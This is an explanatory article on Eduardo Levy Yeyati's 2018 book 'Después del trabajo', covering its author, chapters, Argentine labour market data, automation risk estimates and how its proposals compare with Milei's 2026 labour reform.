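# Eduardo Levy Yeyati's "Después del trabajo" (2018) on Argentine employment and automation

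## What is the book, and how was it received?

*Después del trabajo. El empleo argentino en la cuarta revolución industrial* ("After Work: Argentine Employment in the Fourth Industrial Revolution") is a book by the Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati on what automation may do to jobs in Argentina. Sudamericana, a Buenos Aires publisher, published the 352-page book in May 2018. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the term "fourth industrial revolution" for the current wave of artificial intelligence, robotics and digital platforms. In 2018, a third of Argentina's wage earners worked off the books, and more than four in ten people of working age had not finished secondary school. People debating these technologies often assume a rich country, where most people have an employer, a contract and a school diploma.

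The book is easy to confuse with a later, unrelated one that has the same main title in Spanish. Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek's history of the home and the struggle for free time came out in Argentina in 2024, and González Foutel (2026) reviews it in *Reseña de Después del trabajo*.

### The author

Levy Yeyati worked in monetary economics before he turned to the future of work. He studied civil engineering at the Universidad de Buenos Aires and received a doctorate in economics from the University of Pennsylvania in 1996. His curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Eduardo Levy Yeyati*, lists 54 refereed articles, the great majority on exchange rates, dollarisation, banking and debt. Only one is about labour market policy, and it was published after the book. In 2002, after Argentina's fixed exchange rate collapsed, he was chief economist of the central bank and helped run its response to the banking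 crisis. He then worked at the World Bank and Barclays Capital, and in 2011 he co-founded a consultancy, Elypsis.

One of Levy Yeyati's early jobs was related to the book's subject. In 1991 and 1992 he directed the statistics department of the national social security agency, where he coordinated its data on formal employment and wages. Explaining his change of subject to El Cronista years later, he said he had started by studying work, noticed that much of what was happening there had to do with technology, and kept going. He also writes novels. His biography at Planeta de Libros, which published his 2024 book *Automatizados*, lists *Gallo* (2008) and *Culebrón* (2013) alongside his essays.

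His time in government matters more for reading the book, which appeared just after he had spent two years drafting reforms, some of them to the institutions it discusses. In 2016 and 2017 he led a team of ten in the office of the chief of cabinet, which prepared President Mauricio Macri's four-year plan. By his own description, the plan laid the basis for the government's proposals on taxes, public finances, social security and labour law. He then directed Argentina 2030, the government's long-range planning programme, and chaired its Presidential Council, a group of senior experts who advised Macri on reforms. By the time the book appeared, he had left that post and was the founding dean of the School of Government at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, a private university in Buenos Aires, where he also set up CEPE, a centre for evidence-based policy. Luca Sartorio, who coordinated CEPE's programme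 on the future of work, collaborated on the book, according to the author's note in Sartorio (2019), an article in the magazine *Nueva Sociedad*.

### The ten chapters

The chapter plan comes from Colabello (2019), in *Después del trabajo. El empleo argentino en la cuarta revolución industrial*, a review that borrows the book's own title. It runs:

1. "Introduction and instructions for use": what technology may do to equality, welfare and culture.
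2. "Damage control: spot the difference": where automation leads, and what becomes of work in its present form.
3. "The other substitution: the dependencies of independent work": whether more people will work without an employer, and what then happens to their social benefits.
4. "Argentine work: in the risk zone": why Argentine employment will not escape the effects.
5. "An unhappy world: the dystopia of technological unemployment": a dark version of the future. The Spanish title plays on that of Huxley's *Brave New World*, *Un mundo feliz*.
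6. "The visible hand of the state": education and social security.
7. "Universal income": what a regular cash payment to everyone would do to people's willingness to work, and what it would cost the treasury.
8. "A history of work: from the Greek sage to the conspicuous worker": how the value that societies place on work has changed.
9. "The next 20 years": a period of changes that were until recently unthinkable, and the challenge they pose for public policy.
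10. "The future of work: academic annex": whether people will work more or less, and, more crucially, what kinds of work will remain.

The book's order is slightly odd. The history comes eighth. An economist would normally open with how much work there will be and of what kind, but the technical treatment of that question is in an annex. Only one chapter has Argentina in its title, although Argentine material also appears throughout the discussion of self-employment and social protection.

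### The labour market in 2017

Three months before the book came out, Levy Yeyati and three co-authors completed a map of Argentine employment for the Argentina 2030 programme. A network of university economists later reissued it in *Radiografía del Trabajo Argentino* ("An X-ray of Argentine Work"; Levy Yeyati, Favata and colleagues, 2021). The map's figures are not from the book, but they describe the same labour market at the same time. Most come from the official household survey, which covers only 31 urban areas.

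Of the 28 million Argentines aged 15 to 64, 61% had a job, 6% were looking for one, and the remaining third were neither working nor looking for work. The employment rate was about six percentage points below the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The gap was due to women, whose rate was nine points lower. Closing it would have required another 1.7 million people to have jobs.

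The people who did have jobs divided up as follows, from the second half of 2016 to the first half of 2017.

| Type of work | Share of employed people |
|---|---|
| Wage earners, private sector, registered | 33.8% |
| Wage earners, private sector, unregistered | 23.7% |
| Wage earners, public sector, registered | 16.0% |
| Wage earners, public sector, unregistered | 1.5% |
| Own-account workers with secondary schooling or less | 14.6% |
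| Own-account workers with higher education | 5.9% |
| Employers | 3.8% |
| Unpaid family workers (the remainder) | 0.7% |

"Unregistered" here refers to informal work, which is done outside labour registration and social security contributions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count a wage earner as informal if no pension contribution is deducted from the wage. By that test, one wage earner in three was informal, and about two in five in the private sector. Such workers typically also lack paid holidays, sick leave and employment-based health insurance. Informality ranged from close to zero in oil to 72% in domestic service, which employed more than 8% of working Argentines, compared with about 1% of workers across the OECD.

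The test does not apply to people without an employer, so the paper uses education as a rough proxy to divide them into two groups. About 70% of own-account workers, such as street vendors, bricklayers doing odd jobs and seamstresses working from home, have no schooling beyond secondary level. The other 30% are people like architects and freelance consultants. Poverty rates support this division. Between 46% and 48% of households headed by an informal wage earner or a less educated own-account worker were poor, compared with around 15% of those headed by a registered wage earner or a better educated self-employed worker.

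The monotributo, Argentina's simplified tax and social security regime for small independent workers, falls between registered employment and working entirely off the books. One monthly payment covers taxes, a pension contribution and basic health insurance. In Colabello's account, the book treats the regime with some suspicion. It gives the self-employed a simple system and modest protection, but private firms and the state also use it to hire what are really regular employees, without the obligations of an employment contract. Self-employed people under the general regime, the *autónomos*, fare worse in one respect, since they pay heavy tax and pension charges and get little more than a meagre pension contribution in return. Below both groups are workers, self-employed or not, who have no formal benefits. The book describes their number as hard to estimate but surely very large. The survey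 measures the wage earners among them but is much less reliable on the self-employed. Disguised employment also blurs the line between the two, so the figures in the table are less precise than their decimals suggest.

The unemployment rate is a poor guide to the state of the labour market. In 2016 it was 8.5% of the active population (everyone who has a job or is looking for one), not far above the OECD's 7.4%. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that almost 45% of the active population, or 9 million people, had what they call problems of labour insertion. Informal wage earners made up 22 percentage points of that, less educated own-account workers 13, and the unemployed a little over 8. People aged 15 to 24 were 14% of the active population but 42% of the unemployed.

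Schooling was the other weak point. Among people of working age, 56% had finished secondary school and 16% had completed a higher degree. Nearly half of those aged 25 to 35 had started some level of education and not finished it, which puts them at a disadvantage if, as the paper suggests, employers reward the diploma more than the years spent studying. One in five people aged 15 to 24 was neither studying nor working, twice the OECD rate. On the demand side, high-skilled occupations (managers, professionals and technicians) accounted for 24% of jobs, compared with a typical 17% in upper-middle-income countries and 38% in rich ones. That share had hardly changed since 2000, while it rose elsewhere. The share of middle-skilled jobs grew instead, mostly in services and commerce, as low-skilled jobs fell from 22% to 14% of the total between 2000 and 2016.

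The pay advantage of education fell in Argentina between 2003–2006 and 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology was already transforming work there. If new machines had been raising demand for educated people faster than schools could supply them, the advantage should have grown. Other things equal, university graduates earned about 100% more per hour than people who had not finished primary school in 2003–2006, and about 75% more in 2017. For a secondary diploma, the advantage fell from 50% to 34%. The paper offers two explanations without choosing between them. The economy may have demanded few skilled workers relative to the number it was educating, or minimum wages and collective agreements may have narrowed pay differences. The second could have hidden an effect of technology, so the figures neither show such an effect nor rule one out.

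Employment and registration in Argentina improved quickly from 2004 to 2008, while the economy boomed, and more slowly until 2011. The economy then stagnated, private registered employment lost ground, and public hiring kept the registration rate up. The labour market was in trouble in 2018 for reasons that had little to do with robots, and any effects of automation would fall on a market that was already weak. Levy Yeyati returned to the subject a year later with Montané, one of his co-authors. *Mapa del trabajo argentino 2019* (Levy Yeyati and Montané, 2019) argues that a debate about jobs has to look past unemployment figures and wage negotiations to the people who are missing from the employment map.

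### Reception

Levy Yeyati presented the book on 23 May 2018 at CARI, the Argentine council for international relations. He spoke alongside Gustavo Béliz, a former interior and justice minister who was then director of INTAL, the Inter-American Development Bank's institute for regional integration. Francisco de Santibañes moderated. According to the council's write-up (Wakeman, 2018), Levy Yeyati said that the eight-hour day was dying out, and that people feared this because they equated losing work with losing income. Béliz largely agreed. He added that in Latin America, the most unequal region in the world, the new technologies could reduce inequality or make it permanent, depending on how governments responded. He also worried that artificial intelligence might replace the few programmers Argentina had. Wakeman describes the book as optimistic, with a warning for a country that resists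 change. The two speakers closed by advising Argentines to be "neither optimistic nor pessimistic" about technology itself.

The audience at the book launch was friendly. Levy Yeyati's curriculum vitae lists him as a consulting member of the council, and book launches rarely draw criticism anyway.

Carlos Colabello, who teaches economic history at the Universidad Nacional de Cuyo, published a sympathetic six-page review in the regional economics journal *Cuyonomics* in the second half of 2019. He finds the writing clear and attractive and agrees with the stress on education. Most of the review is about schooling and social security, where he tends to extend Levy Yeyati's arguments rather than dispute them. He doubts, however, that employees and employers will remain useful categories for thinking about work. He also notes that the hopeful last page, which describes technology as "the door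 to a better future", gives workers no role in looking for the key.

The traceable record of the book's reception consists of little more than a launch among colleagues and one favourable academic review, which is too little to show what Argentine economists, unions or newspapers in general thought of it. Press coverage from the period is more about Levy Yeyati as a public commentator on employment than about the book. At the 2019 colloquium of IDEA, the business association whose annual meeting draws much of Argentina's corporate leadership, he spoke on a panel about job creation and the future of work. El Cronista reported his complaint that Argentina was "overdiagnosed and under-executed", and that he had said the same thing at the meeting two years earlier.

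## How does the book expect technology to change Argentine jobs?

*Technology and the Future of Work*, a 2018 article by Levy Yeyati and Sartorio in Harvard's Latin America Policy Journal, is the closest thing to an author's summary of the book's economics. They say in a note that it borrows from the book, which was about to come out.

### From tasks to contracts

"Después del trabajo" starts with tasks, because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. Machines first take over routine tasks, whose steps are clear enough to write down as instructions. Much factory work and office administration is routine in this sense. Other tasks are hard to write down. Managers and professionals have to persuade people and solve new problems, while cleaners, cooks, guards and carers have to adapt to places and people they cannot predict. Economists link both cases to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's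 remark that people know more than they can tell.

Routine tasks are most common in middle-skilled jobs. In rich countries, from about the 1980s, those jobs shrank as a share of employment while the shares of high-skilled and low-skilled jobs grew, a pattern known as job polarisation. A rival explanation is that firms moved factory and office jobs to cheaper countries, but could not move services such as haircuts. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio favour technology as the explanation. In the studies they cite, how easily a firm could move a job abroad explains much less once researchers account for the effect of machines.

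The relative pay of waiters and cleaners did not rise even though demand for them grew. One reason is that new technology makes an engineer's work more valuable, while a waiter's day, as Sartorio observes in his 2019 article, is practically the same as it was 80 years ago. The other is competition from people who have lost mid-level jobs. Few of them can retrain as engineers, so they apply for work with low entry requirements, which pushes down wages for that work.

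In his Americas Quarterly article *Latin American Cities and the Future of Work*, Levy Yeyati writes that the polarisation account needs revising because artificial intelligence was beginning to reach drivers and delivery workers at the lower end and, to a lesser extent, doctors, accountants and programmers at the upper end. He expects new jobs to be increasingly independent, without an employer and often precarious. He thinks the work that lasts will need either social intelligence, as in elder care and primary teaching, or creativity. On creativity, he draws on Walter Benjamin's idea that a perfect copy of the Mona Lisa lacks the aura of the original. Levy Yeyati believes AI cannot reproduce that aura, so many artists and artisans would remain in demand.

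The evidence for this last step was much thinner than for the others. Economists had measured the decline of middle-skilled jobs in many rich countries, but Sartorio acknowledges that independent work had not yet grown strongly as a share of world employment. He expected it to grow as digital platforms spread.

### What is different in Argentina

Levy Yeyati and Sartorio think Latin America is more exposed to technological unemployment than rich countries are, and they wrote partly to answer people who regard it as a rich country's problem. They say that almost all of the region's workers would fall in the lower two-thirds of the American skill scale, which they describe as the most vulnerable part.

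The claim that a mostly low-skilled workforce is more exposed to automation is weaker than the rest of the argument. On the polarisation account, low-skilled jobs were relatively safe from machines, so such a workforce is more exposed only if its work is more routine than low-skilled work in rich countries, or if machines have started to do non-routine low-skilled work well. The article relies on World Bank estimates for the first condition, and those estimates have their own problems. The Americas Quarterly article argues the second. It was also unclear whether the share of middle-skilled jobs was shrinking in Latin America. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio cite a study of Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru in the 2000s that found polarisation only in Chile and Mexico, and they consider the period too short to settle the matter. In Argentina the share of middle-skilled jobs had grown since 2000.

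Levy Yeyati and Sartorio make a stronger case about independent work. In rich countries, people worry that freelancing will replace careers with full benefits. In Latin America, independent work is mostly informal work that pays less than the minimum wage, done by low-skilled people whom employers do not hire. They cite the book for the figure that 70% of Argentina's independent workers are full-time freelancers, compared with 44% in advanced economies, so freelancing is probably the main living for most of them. Technology could hurt these workers in two ways, by taking over their routine tasks and by pushing people who have lost salaried jobs into the same trades.

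Independent work looks much better in a McKinsey survey of 8,000 people in high-income countries, where about 70% of the independent workers said they had chosen to work that way. Sartorio doubts that this applies to poorer countries, where the typical self-employed person has more in common with a subsistence farmer or a domestic worker than with a highly skilled freelancer. He adds that in Latin America many social benefits come only with a registered job. Someone who leaves such a job for informal self-employment can therefore lose protection even if their income doesn't fall.

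Levy Yeyati also considers the age of the workforce. He distinguishes the stock of workers, who are already in the labour market, from the flow, who are entering it from education. School reform reaches only the flow. According to Wakeman, he said at the book's presentation that the workforce of the next 25 years would be people who already had jobs and households, not current secondary school pupils. Colabello reports that the book describes retraining a 40-year-old as possible but fairly unlikely. Colabello objects that the distinction between stock and flow will lose its meaning as change speeds up, because everyone will be retraining all the time. This objection assumes that adults can retrain, which Levy Yeyati doubts.

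### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne examined more than 700 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The Inter-American Development Bank says their estimate covers the next decade or two. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and two colleagues, in a paper for the OECD, put the figure at 9%. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio explain that both teams used the same automation scores, but Frey and Osborne applied them to whole occupations, while the OECD team matched them to survey data on the tasks that individual workers did.

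In a hypothetical office, ten clerks share a job title. Two spend most of the week entering data. The other eight do a little of that but mostly handle complaints and sort out other people's mistakes. The standard description of the occupation mostly lists data entry and filing, so an analyst who scores occupations counts all ten jobs as high-risk. A second analyst, who asks each clerk what they do all day, counts only two, even though both analysts agree completely about what a machine can do. If the standard description had been mostly about complaints, the first analyst would have counted no jobs at risk and missed the two.

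The estimates also depend on how much of an occupation must be automatable before it counts as at risk. McKinsey estimated that machines could do all the activities in fewer than 5% of occupations, but at least 30% of the activities in 60% of occupations. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio point out that domestic service survived the dishwasher and the washing machine. Nofal, Coremberg and Sartorio (2018), in *Data, measurement and initiatives for inclusive digitalization and future of work*, separate the potential scope of automation from its actual impact, which costs, laws and social resistance can delay. The figures also exclude new jobs that might appear, so it is hard to judge whether 47% is a lot or 9% a little. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio conclude that nobody can say with much confidence how many jobs in a given occupation will disappear by a given year. They still find the estimates useful for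 comparing occupations, since warehouse work is plainly easier to automate than care of the elderly.

Most estimates for Argentina used the method that gives high numbers. *La tendencia de automatización del trabajo en Argentina*, by Nahirñak and O'Connor, reports an exercise that applied Frey and Osborne's scores to the official household survey for the second quarter of 2016.

| Sector | Average probability of automation |
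|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.24 |
| Research and development | 0.28 |
| Health and social services | 0.42 |
| All sectors | 0.62 |
| Commerce (1.9 million workers) | 0.78 |
| Office administration and support | 0.84 |

Street vendors and unskilled farm labourers had some of the highest scores. That supports the claim that the bottom of the Argentine labour market is exposed, but only if an Argentine street vendor does roughly the same tasks as the American worker whose occupation Frey and Osborne scored. In *El riesgo de automatización en Argentina*, Bonavida Foschiatti (2020) took an approach closer to Levy Yeyati's reasoning and built an index of how routine each occupation's tasks are. The Government of Argentina has since made a similar calculation for generative AI. It found that 54% of formal private jobs were in occupations where such systems could do at least half of the tasks, though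 the percentage would change with a different cut-off.

### Did Argentina lead the world?

Some claims in the Argentine debate went well beyond these estimates. The entrepreneur Santiago Bilinkis told an audience that Argentina led the world in the percentage of jobs that robots would replace. La Nación's *En vez de repartir el dinero se podrá distribuir el trabajo*, which reports the talk, gives no source for the claim.

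The book's view of automation probably draws on the World Bank's 2016 report *Digital Dividends*, which the bank presented in Buenos Aires, according to El Cronista. Nahirñak and O'Connor reproduce the report's figures for 11 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Judged only on technical feasibility, 64.6% of Argentine jobs could be automated, the fourth-lowest share of the 11. Shares ranged from 62.2% in the Dominican Republic to 75.3% in Guatemala.

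The bank published a second set of figures that allowed for slower adoption of technology in less developed countries. This adjustment cut the shares of nine countries by between 17 and 29 percentage points but left those of Argentina and Uruguay unchanged. Argentina therefore rose to first place among the 11 countries ranked, all in one region, although its jobs were no more routine than its neighbours'. The 64.6% figure was also based on Frey and Osborne's scores for American occupations. It measured how many jobs machines might technically be able to do, but Bilinkis, if this was his source, presented it as the number they were going to replace.

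### Would work run out?

In the best-known study of whether automation reduces the total number of jobs, the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons examined 19 developed economies over about four decades. When productivity rose in one industry, employment in that industry fell, but employment elsewhere increased. Sartorio describes three ways this happens. Suppose a dairy automates its bottling and lays off bottlers. It now sells more milk, so it buys more from farms and carton makers. Its milk is cheaper, so cheese makers have lower costs and can expand. Households also spend less on milk, so they have more to spend on other things. Across the 19 economies, the employment gains slightly exceeded the losses.

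The Inter-American Development Bank notes that labour's share of income still shrank, and that the study does not look at inequality among workers. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio raise a more basic doubt, because the result depends on automation arriving in one industry at a time, so that other industries can absorb the displaced workers. They ask what would happen if automation reached every industry at once, but do not answer. The study also covered only developed economies. Argentina's economy had stagnated since 2011, and firms that are not growing are less likely to hire the dairy's bottlers.

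The book has a whole chapter on the dystopia of technological unemployment, but Levy Yeyati seems to have meant it as a scenario rather than a forecast. Colabello describes it as presenting "a possible future", and Sartorio titles his section on the end of employment "The threat that wasn't". Colabello's account of the book's ending also supports this reading. Levy Yeyati urges readers not to rush to conclusions, and thinks the most likely outcome is a healthy balance between growth and distribution. Market discipline and employers' need to sell what they produce would help bring this about, but it also depends on redistribution by the state.

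Seven months after the book appeared, Ramiro Albrieu and Martín Rapetti published *¿Robots en las pampas?*, a set of scenarios for Argentina, at CIPPEC, a Buenos Aires think tank that Levy Yeyati had once headed. They divided 20 people from business, unions, civil society and universities into four equal groups and asked each group to imagine the country ten years ahead, stressing that they were not trying to predict the future. The scenarios differ in how widely firms adopt new technology and how well workers acquire the skills to go with it.

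| Scenario | Technology adoption | Workers' skills | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El Mundo Rosa* (the rosy world) | High | High | Workers move into better jobs, and wages rise with productivity |
| *Leve Enfermedad Holandesa* (mild Dutch disease) | Low | High | Routine jobs survive, wages stagnate and many workers are overqualified |
| *El Aguante* (holding out) | Low | Low | Technological unemployment stays hidden in precarious, unproductive work |
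| *Italia '90* | High | Low | Displaced workers cannot move up, and unemployment reaches double digits |

The rosy world is called that because the group that described it doubted that Argentina could get there. Economists use the term Dutch disease for an economy that relies on its natural resources and fails to diversify. *Italia '90* refers to Argentina's team at the 1990 World Cup, which had one exceptional player and ten much weaker ones. It also refers to the early 1990s, when rapid restructuring left Argentina with lasting unemployment.

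Open technological unemployment appears in only one of the four scenarios, which requires firms to automate much faster than Argentine firms were doing. Albrieu and Rapetti cite a World Bank index that placed Argentine companies far behind those of Japan, Germany and the United States in digital adoption. Oddly, the bank's automation estimate for Argentina did not adjust for slow adoption. In *Revolución digital y empleo en América Latina*, Levy Yeyati (2020) likewise placed the region at an early stage of the technological revolution. Without a change of policy, Albrieu and Rapetti expected Argentina to end up in *El Aguante*. If so, the more immediate danger was too little technology, which would lead to bad jobs rather than unemployment. This fits Levy Yeyati's account of informal self-employment better than his chapter on technological unemployment.

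### Employees and employers

Colabello objects more generally that much of the book's analysis is about creating or destroying jobs and protecting employees. He cites the book's figure that employees made up 75% of the active population in the core economies in 1975, and asks what happens if that share starts to fall. Work might come to resemble the relationship between a service provider and a customer, and analysts would then need new categories.

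This complaint is only partly fair about the book's coverage, which includes a chapter on independent work, but it is fairer about the reasoning. The book places self-employment at the end of a sequence that runs from routine tasks to precarious freelancing, as the work people turn to when a salaried job disappears, but many Argentines had been self-employed all along.

Three-quarters of working people in Argentina still earned a wage, so the categories of employee and employer were not obsolete. But poverty was more closely related to schooling and whether someone's work was registered than to whether they had a boss. Schooling and registration were probably also better predictors of who would suffer most from automation.

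## What policies does the book propose, and what became of them?

The book's proposals address those two weaknesses, schooling and registration. Levy Yeyati wants adults to retrain several times in their lives, and he wants unions, firms and the state to pay for that training together. He also wants social protection to depend less on having an employment contract, and he devotes a chapter to universal income. His 2020 paper for Di Tella's School of Government, on the digital revolution in Latin America, covers much the same employment, education and income distribution policies.

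### Short courses, repeated

Colabello reports that the book questions whether schools and universities should keep training students for fixed professional roles when those graduates have trouble finding work. Levy Yeyati prefers a less formal system that adapts to what students and firms want and gets people into work early. He recommends dual education, which divides training between the classroom and a firm. The courses should be short, because people will probably need several over a working life and because working adults cannot stop for years to study.

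Levy Yeyati's later research supports training but gives little support to short courses. Levy Yeyati, Montané and Sartorio (2019) circulated a review of randomised trials of employment programmes. The published version, *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025), covers 102 programmes from 73 studies, with 668 estimates of effects on earnings or employment. Such trials assign places at random, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. The estimates generally compare everyone offered a place, including people who never attended, with everyone who was not, so they may understate the benefit to those who attended.

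| Type of programme | Number of programmes | Median effect on earnings | Median effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training | 46 | +7.7% | +6.7% |
| Support for independent workers and very small businesses | 24 | +16.5% | +11% |
| Wage subsidies and public works | 10 | +16.7% | about +11% |
| Help with job search | 22 | about zero | +2.6% |

The estimates vary a lot around the medians. About a third of all estimates were positive and statistically significant, and most of the rest were too imprecise or too small to distinguish from zero.

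Among the vocational programmes, those lasting more than a year had the best results. The comparison is rough because the baseline is programmes of unreported length, but an earlier review of Latin American programmes, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite, also found that short ones were less likely to work. Neither review tests the book's proposal, a series of short courses spread over a career. Later courses might build on earlier ones, but defenders of the proposal still have to explain why a series would work when single short courses often don't.

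There is even less evidence on dual education. Nearly half of the vocational programmes in the review included some work experience, but the review does not estimate whether these did better than the rest. It finds little evidence that programmes worked better when private firms or charities helped design or deliver them. Individual follow-up and payments to trainees were more promising.

The trials also provide little evidence on retraining a 40-year-old, which Levy Yeyati considers unlikely to succeed, because participants were under 28 on average. Across all types of programme combined, results were weaker for people over 24, but that gap is not statistically significant for vocational training alone.

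The most awkward finding for Argentina is that vocational programmes were more likely to show a clear benefit when the economy was growing and unemployment was low. Earlier reviews disagree on this, and one found better results in recessions. If the trial results are right, though, a stagnant economy is a poor place to rely on retraining, because retrained workers still need employers who are hiring.

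Levy Yeyati kept pressing for training after 2018. El Cronista reported that at the 2019 IDEA colloquium he complained about diagnosis without action and called for progress on vocational training. In May 2020 he told the business magazine Apertura that Argentina urgently needed a vocational training institute to coordinate retraining for people who lost their jobs in the pandemic.

The closest match in later legislation is part of President Javier Milei's second labour reform, Law 27,802, which Congress passed in February 2026. The law, published in the Boletín Oficial as the *Ley de Modernización Laboral*, creates a Basic Labour Training Programme in two parts. One teaches reading, speaking, mathematics and digital skills, mainly to people who did not finish their education. The other offers initial training in a branch of the regional economy, chosen with future demand in mind. The two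 articles on the programme set no budget and do not require firms to take part. The programme is also meant to get people into a first job, whereas the book is more concerned with people who will have to change jobs at 40. The resemblance does not show that the book influenced the law, because vocational training is such a common idea.

### Three models of labour relations

The book compares three ways of organising relations between workers and employers. In Colabello's summary, the United States deregulated without adding social protection. Union membership, already low, fell further, and wage inequality grew.

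In Germany, unions in competitive, high-value industries kept coordinated wages, rigid collective bargaining and generous job protection, while the country tolerated various kinds of deregulation in services and less productive industries. This led to more precarious work, including "mini-jobs" with poorer social protection, for which the state pays a larger share.

In the Scandinavian model, collective agreements leave wages to discussions within each firm and focus on job security, holidays, leave and training. Unions, firms and the state finance and run a training fund that all employees can use. Bargaining also covers low-skilled and high-skilled service workers and includes more women, so pay differs less between sectors than in Germany.

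Levy Yeyati thinks the Scandinavian model suits Argentina best. Argentina's labour market is already split, as he told the IDEA audience in 2019, and the German model would write that split into law. The training fund also fits his expectation that people will retrain repeatedly, because the right to training does not depend on one employer's goodwill.

The Scandinavian fund is for employees and depends on knowing who they are, but on the 2016–17 figures, registered wage earners made up only half of working Argentines. If firms and unions paid into a fund through the registered payroll, an unregistered cleaner or a street vendor would get nothing from it. Argentina would have adopted Scandinavian institutions and ended up with something close to the German result, good protection for insiders and little for anyone else. The state could open the fund to everyone, but then taxpayers would have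 to cover people for whom no employer contributes. High informality doesn't rule the model out, but Argentina most needs coverage for workers outside the registered payroll, which Scandinavian firms and unions never had to finance on such a scale.

Colabello complains that the worker is missing from the book's closing search for solutions. This is a fair criticism of the ending but a less fair one of the proposals, because the labour model Levy Yeyati recommends gives unions a share in running the system, which makes the omission odd.

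Milei's reform moved some bargaining towards the firm, as in the Scandinavian model the book prefers. In that model, firms negotiate wages while wider agreements continue to protect training and security. Under the text in the Boletín Oficial, an agreement with a narrower scope, such as one for a single company, prevails over a wider one, whichever came first. The rule makes no exception for training or security, so a company agreement can take precedence there too.

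The law also creates a compulsory employment fund, the Fondo de Asistencia Laboral (FAL), but it has little in common with the Scandinavian one.

| | Training fund in the book's preferred model | Argentina's FAL |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | Training | Severance pay and related costs of ending a job |
| Who pays | Unions, firms and the state | Employers: 1% of payroll for large firms, 2.5% for smaller ones |
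| Who runs it | Unions, firms and the state together | An authorised financial manager that the employer chooses |
| Whom it covers | All employees | Employees registered for at least 12 months |

Employers get an equal cut in their social security contributions, so the cost falls largely on the pension system. In May 2026 El Cronista estimated that this diverts about US$2,000 million a year into the capital market. Workers keep the same legal right to severance pay even if the account holds too little to cover it. If the firm closes, any money left in the account normally goes back to the employer.

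The fund has barely started. The law set the start for 1 June 2026 and allowed a delay of up to six months. The government postponed it, most recently in a decree that El Destape's *El gobierno de Milei postergó el arranque del Fondo de Asistencia Laboral* (2026) reported on 20 October. Perfil's *Entra en vigencia el Fondo de Asistencia Laboral* (2026) reports that the fund took effect on 1 December. Employers cannot draw on the money until January 2028, according to InfoRegión's *Entró en vigencia el Fondo de Asistencia Laboral* (2026).

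Other parts of the reform make hiring and firing cheaper. Levy Yeyati had doubted in 2019 that such measures would be enough. He asked the executives at IDEA how many would hire a *piquetero*, a member of the protest movements of unemployed workers, if they could pay a lower wage, and only a few raised their hands. According to El Cronista, he argued that Argentina's split labour market does not respond to price alone, so a labour reform would not necessarily fix it. He accepted subsidies and tax exemptions for hiring, provided they did not go to jobs about to disappear.

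The 2026 law does include a hiring incentive. Employers who hire from certain groups during a one-year window can pay reduced social security contributions on each new worker for four years. The groups include people who had no registered job in December 2025 and people enrolled in the monotributo. This may be the part of the reform with the best evidence behind it, because wage subsidies had the highest median effect on earnings in the trials review, although that figure comes from only ten programmes, three of them public works. Levy Yeyati had wanted incentives to distinguish between jobs with a future and jobs without one, which this one does not do.

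Balinotti (2026), in *La reforma laboral de Milei no seduce todavía a los creadores*, counts 143,458 registered jobs lost since Milei's two labour reforms, the first of which was part of a wider law in 2024. That figure does not show that the reforms caused the losses, and the second reform was only seven months old at the time. In June, labour lawyers told Perfil that they expected constitutional challenges to the second reform, and a bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the *Ley de Actualización Laboral* (2026), would repeal much of both reforms.

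### Protection outside the employment contract

Levy Yeyati thinks social protection depends too much on the employment contract, which becomes a bigger problem if more people work without an employer. Colabello goes further and suggests covering people in every form of work, and even those who do not work. Flexible hiring and social protection would then no longer conflict, since losing a job would not mean losing cover.

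One objection is that if benefits no longer depend on employers' contributions, which are a convenient source of revenue, general taxes have to make up the difference. Another is that employers and workers have less reason to register a job if they can get the same cover without doing so. Proponents can reply that the present arrangement has not produced much registration either.

In a 2026 interview with El Cronista, Levy Yeyati recalled that about 15 years earlier he had proposed replacing contributory pensions with a universal allowance for older people, as in New Zealand, in a paper that circulated in Congress. He acknowledged that most people are devoted to the contributory system, in which workers earn their pensions.

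In 2020 Levy Yeyati called for a special regime for independent workers, arguing that half of Argentina's workers had neither job stability nor social benefits. The Milei government's 2026 law creates a regime for drivers and couriers who work through digital platforms, which gives them some protection but makes them pay for most of it themselves. It classifies them as independent and requires them to pay contributions, which give them access to health insurance and a basic pension. Platforms must pay for training in road safety and in using the app. Workers are also entitled to accident insurance, but the law leaves them and the platforms to agree on who pays for it.

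Another article is relevant to the book's concern about firms that use the monotributo to hire regular employees. Argentine courts normally presume that someone who works under another's direction has an employment contract. The text in the Boletín Oficial removes that presumption for contracts for professional services or trades if the worker issues invoices or receives payment through a bank. A designer who spends every weekday in one firm's office and bills it each month may still be an employee in law, but she now has to prove it. The hiring incentive encourages firms to turn monotributo workers into employees, but this article reduces the legal risk of not doing so.

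The government also abolished the *monotributo social*, a version of the regime for people on low incomes. According to El Cronista, those enrolled moved either to the ordinary monotributo or into informal work. The move into informal work is the opposite of what the book recommends.

### Universal income

The case for paying people outside the labour market depends on how bad the labour market will get. A passage from the book in Universidad Nacional de San Martín's *Boletín de la Economía Mundial* (2019) is gloomier than the ending Colabello describes. Levy Yeyati says there that the long-run effect is hard to predict, but that progress in AI inclines him towards the sceptics, who expect "on average less employment and lower wages". This can be consistent with a healthy balance between growth and distribution, but only with extensive redistribution.

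Colabello lists the questions raised in the book's chapter on universal income but doesn't report a conclusion. Levy Yeyati's clearest statement of his view from the period is a column in La Nación from February 2017. BIEN, an international network that promotes discussion of basic income, summarises it as a call for a pilot like the one Finland had just begun. He described universal income as an idea that still needed a design. A government would have to decide whether to pay everyone or only people with registered jobs, and whether to pay the poor more. He thought Argentina would need years of debate before it was ready to choose, and that a fairly inexpensive experiment would provide the missing information.

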